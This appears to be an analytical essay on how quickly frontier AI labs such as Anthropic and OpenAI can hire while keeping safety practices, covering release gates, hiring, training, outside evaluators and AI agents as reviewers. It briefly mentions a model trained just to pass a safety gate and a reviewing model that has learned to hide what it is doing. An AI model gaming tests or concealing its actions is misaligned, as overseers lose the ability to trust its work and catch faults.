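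None of this measures how carefully people work. A company with plenty of money can keep hiring while its standards fall, and it would appear in a study like this to have escaped the limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount as roughly 940 at the end of 2024, which implies growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year over the next 21 months. That growth shows that Anthropic could keep hiring, but not whether its recruits learned to investigate strange test results.

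### When a practice gives way

The weakest of the four premises is that a practice breaks down once too many people haven't learned it. Weber's laboratory groups did collapse when newcomers joined without knowing the history, but in his game a single cautious player could lower everyone's earnings, which isn't true of much work in a company.

In the company that triples and leaves 40% of its staff untaught, the newcomers do much more damage to secrecy than to review. If eight people chosen at random share access to a secret, and it is safe only when all eight know how to protect it, the chance that they all do is less than 2%. If three people chosen at random review a change, and anyone who knows the practice will catch the fault, they will miss it only when all three are untaught, which happens about 6% of the time.

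A lab can therefore tolerate more untaught staff if it gives fewer people access to each secret and assigns several reviewers to each risky change. This slows work and increases the demand for reviewers. The calculation also holds only if the reviewers work independently. Three reviewers may be no better than one if each expects the others to find the fault.

### Writing practices down and enforcing them

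If careful practice is hard to pass on because it is unwritten, the obvious remedy is to write it down. Rules work better when newcomers can't overlook them, so a lab can turn the important ones into release gates, which block the release of a model or piece of software until it passes a particular check. A new engineer who has never heard of the safety tests then can't release a model until somebody has run them.

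SUBSAFE shows that certification of this kind can survive constant turnover. Tan and Mahoney provide weaker evidence from business. They found that fast-starting investments were more likely to keep growing if the parent company was older, which they attribute to older firms having more routines to pass on. But they measured only the parent's age, and older firms differ in many other ways.

Gates delay harmless releases as well as dangerous ones, and somebody has to keep them up to date. If a gate takes an engineer two hours per release and a lab makes 100 releases a week, the gate takes up the time of five full-time engineers. If most of those releases are trivial, engineers will ask for exemptions, and a manager who grants them all effectively removes the gate.

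Gates also work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. In Tan and Mahoney's study, fast starters slowed down in industries with unpredictable output, perhaps because managers there had to work out what was happening and had less time to teach. A frontier lab is in a similar position whenever a new model behaves in an unfamiliar way. People may also satisfy a gate without serving its purpose, for example by training a model just to pass the test. A gate could have held up work on Boeing's door plug until somebody wrote the removal record, but it couldn't have taught anyone to notice a danger missing from the instructions.

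### Hiring people who are already careful

A company has less to teach if its recruits already have the right habits. Anthropic uses its culture interview to look for people who would put safety first, but a lab could also look for people who have done so in earlier jobs. Someone who has spent ten years in a nuclear plant or an airline's maintenance department has probably reported near misses and stopped work over a doubtful reading, and may have had to tell an impatient manager that the job would take another day.

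Such recruits would raise m. If each experienced colleague can teach one ordinary recruit a year, and half of all recruits need only half as much teaching, the average recruit takes three quarters of the usual time. m then rises from 1 to 1.33, and the limit from 1.8 to 2.1, which would be just enough for OpenAI's planned pace.

The halved teaching time is a guess, and Penrose's argument gives reason to doubt it, because new hires have no experience of working in the firm's own team. They also bring habits suited to other dangers. An aircraft engineer may expect a design to stay the same for years after approval, but a lab replaces its models every few months. A nuclear engineer may ask for proof that a model is safe when nobody knows how to provide it. Rickover turned away most experienced submariners for similar reasons.

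Selection also takes longer and leaves fewer candidates. A lab that needs 70 new people a week will be tempted to relax its standard in a month when hiring falls short, and the effect may not show until the people hired that month are interviewing others.

### Better teaching, and who may interview

Another way to raise m is to take some of the teaching away from busy colleagues. The FAA uses simulators and contract instructors, so trainees can practise handling a crisis without a real emergency or a working controller to teach them. A lab could build similar exercises from its own past incidents. Recruits would get the logs of a model that misbehaved, with the outcome removed, and decide whether to stop the test. Their instructor could then show them what the original team missed.

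If every recruit spent four weeks on such a course and Anthropic kept hiring 70 people a week, about 280 employees, or 5% of its staff, would be in training at any time. That seems manageable, although the best instructors would be the people most needed for other work. A course also can't replace practice on the job, which is how aircraft carrier crews learn most of their work. The FAA's high failure rate is wasteful, but it makes passing some evidence of a trainee's ability. A lab, though, may be reluctant to fail someone it worked hard to recruit.

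A lab can also wait until new employees have been there for, say, nine months before letting them interview candidates, so that people still learning its practices don't choose the next hires. Anthropic needs about 140 culture interviewers, which would be only about one in 19 of the employees who had been there that long in September 2026. Technical interviews are harder to staff this way, because a new research team may have only one or two long-serving members.

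Veterans may pick people like themselves, and uniform teams may cope worse with growth. *Reinvestigating Penrose’s growth theory through the lens of upper echelons theory* (2018) studied listed Taiwanese manufacturers and linked the slowdown after fast growth to top managers who resembled one another in education, function and length of service. A lab could let newcomers sit in on interviews and give an opinion without a vote, so that the interviewers would at least hear their doubts.

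### Growing some teams faster than others

A company can apply the formula to only some of its teams. A new salesperson who never learns to judge a strange test result does little harm if somebody else judges it. A lab could therefore let its sales teams double while limiting growth in the teams that train models, control access to them and decide on releases.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 people, 300 of them in safety-critical teams. The lab doubles in a year, but those teams grow by only 30%, to 390. The rest of the lab grows from 700 people to 1,610, a factor of 2.3. The critical teams grow by a factor of 1.3, well within the limit of 1.8.

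Outside partners can also take on some of the growth. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets, because franchisees supply much of the management. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* reports that OpenAI has an alliance with consulting firms such as McKinsey for Frontier, its platform for AI agents in large companies. Many of the planned recruits would probably also work on Frontier.

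But the line between critical and other jobs is hard to draw in this work. An engineer who connects an AI agent to a bank's payment system belongs to a commercial team, yet may decide what the agent can do if it goes wrong. A lab would have to classify people by the damage they could do, not by department, and some of the fastest-growing jobs would count as critical.

The critical teams' share of the staff also falls, in the example from 30% to just under 20%, so each member has four other colleagues to support instead of about two. More salespeople promise more launch dates. If the people who can stop a launch now hear from twice as many colleagues who want it, they will find it harder to act on the habits the lab has protected.

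### Checks that don't depend on culture

An outside evaluator can find a dangerous fault even if nobody inside the lab is looking for one. It has its own staff and doesn't own shares in the lab, so hiring at the lab won't weaken the evaluator's habits. But the lab has to accept delay and the risk of letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets.

Outsiders usually see only what the company shows them. The FAA supervised Boeing but did not prevent the door plug accident. Evaluators also need staff who understand frontier models, and the labs can pay those people much more. If evaluators have to keep up with fast-growing labs, Penrose's limit will apply to the evaluators as well.

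Anthropic's trustees provide a different kind of check because they can choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic says they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They could remove directors who ignored a serious danger. But they act through the board, so they can't be expected to notice a flawed test, and Mowshowitz thinks their trust still looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". If a chief executive wanted to ignore an outside evaluator's findings, the trust could protect the evaluator, which is probably more useful than trying to do the evaluator's job.

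### The costs of hiring slowly

A company that hires too slowly may wear out its staff, and exhausted people are poor judges of whether a test result looks strange. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), which draws on BBC interviews, reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. One former OpenAI employee said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken".

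However, both companies were hiring very fast when these people were exhausted. Extra staff reduce overwork only if managers don't respond by starting more projects, and training the recruits adds to experienced employees' hours at first.

The FAA is a clearer case of too little hiring. It fell 1,362 controllers short of its hiring targets between 2013 and 2015. Such a shortage is slow to repair because training takes years, and between 2023 and 2025 the FAA relied on compulsory overtime at levels that it says "far exceed any reasonable use". It warns that chronic overtime leads to fatigue, burnout and resignations, and each resignation leaves fewer people to teach trainees.

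Even in air traffic control, hiring isn't the only remedy. Controllers spent about 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA still draws up rosters by hand, and thinks modern scheduling could raise the time spent directing traffic to more than five hours, enough to meet its staffing targets. A lab that feels short of people could likewise first look at how its current staff spend their time.

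Thin staffing hurts safety teams sooner than most others because some of their posts can't be left empty. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people allowing for holidays and sick leave. A lab with eight safety staff could watch its models day and night but would have only three people left to test new ones. If only one of the eight understands the alarm system, the lab has the same weakness as Boeing's door team.

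Very small organisations also find it hard to check themselves. In a group of ten, everyone has probably helped to build the model, so nobody can review it independently. The members may be close friends, which makes it easier to mention a worry but harder to accuse somebody of carelessness. If two people resign, the group loses a fifth of its experience. Small groups are good at preserving their practices, including any bad ones they started with.

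A careful lab that grows slowly may also lose customers and researchers to a less careful one. This is a serious objection to slow growth, but every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and Anthropic has already used competition to justify dropping a safety pledge.

These drawbacks are mostly arguments against hardly growing at all. If m is 1 and a tenth of the staff leave each year, a lab could still grow by 80% a year, which is faster than Rickover's submarine force grew. If m is 0.2, the choice is much harder, because a lab that kept to the limit would have to accept almost no growth in its most dangerous work.

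### Can AI replace the new staff?

A lab might avoid the problem if AI did the work that recruits would have done. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year. At the old ratio, it would have needed about 25,000 people to earn the same revenue, instead of 5,300. The increase doesn't measure how much work AI did, since revenue also rises when customers buy more of an existing product. But the company still nearly tripled its staff, so AI has not yet ended its demand for new employees.

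Employees at the labs told the BBC that AI tools hadn't reduced the work expected of them, and that managers often asked for more output. At Anthropic, each hour an employee works now comes with six hours of agents' work to check. If checking an hour of an agent's work properly takes ten minutes, an employee with six agents has no time for anything else, and even at five minutes, checking takes up half the week. Experienced employees are still strained, but by reviewing agents rather than teaching newcomers.

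Agents have one large advantage over recruits, which is that a lab can give every copy of a model the same instructions on the same day, so it doesn't need one experienced colleague for each newcomer. An agent can also run a tedious safety test equally thoroughly at any hour. It could answer recruits' routine questions too, which would give their colleagues more time for the difficult ones and so raise m.

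The disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Three copies may all miss a fault that one of three reviewers with different backgrounds might have caught. When the lab replaces the model, it replaces all of those reviewers at once, which is a more abrupt change than tripling a company's staff in a year. Staff then have to find out whether the new version is careful in the ways they relied on. This is harder if the model has learned to hide what it is doing.

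According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. If that succeeds, a lab might need fewer researchers and could slow its hiring to a safer pace. But the remaining staff would have to judge work that changed faster and that they had done less of themselves.

Labs would also need a way to develop experienced researchers. Researchers learn to judge a strange result partly by running hundreds of ordinary tests, and agents are taking over this routine work. Junior positions already make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. A lab that stops training beginners reduces the load on its experienced staff this year, but in five years it may have too few people who can tell when an agent is wrong.
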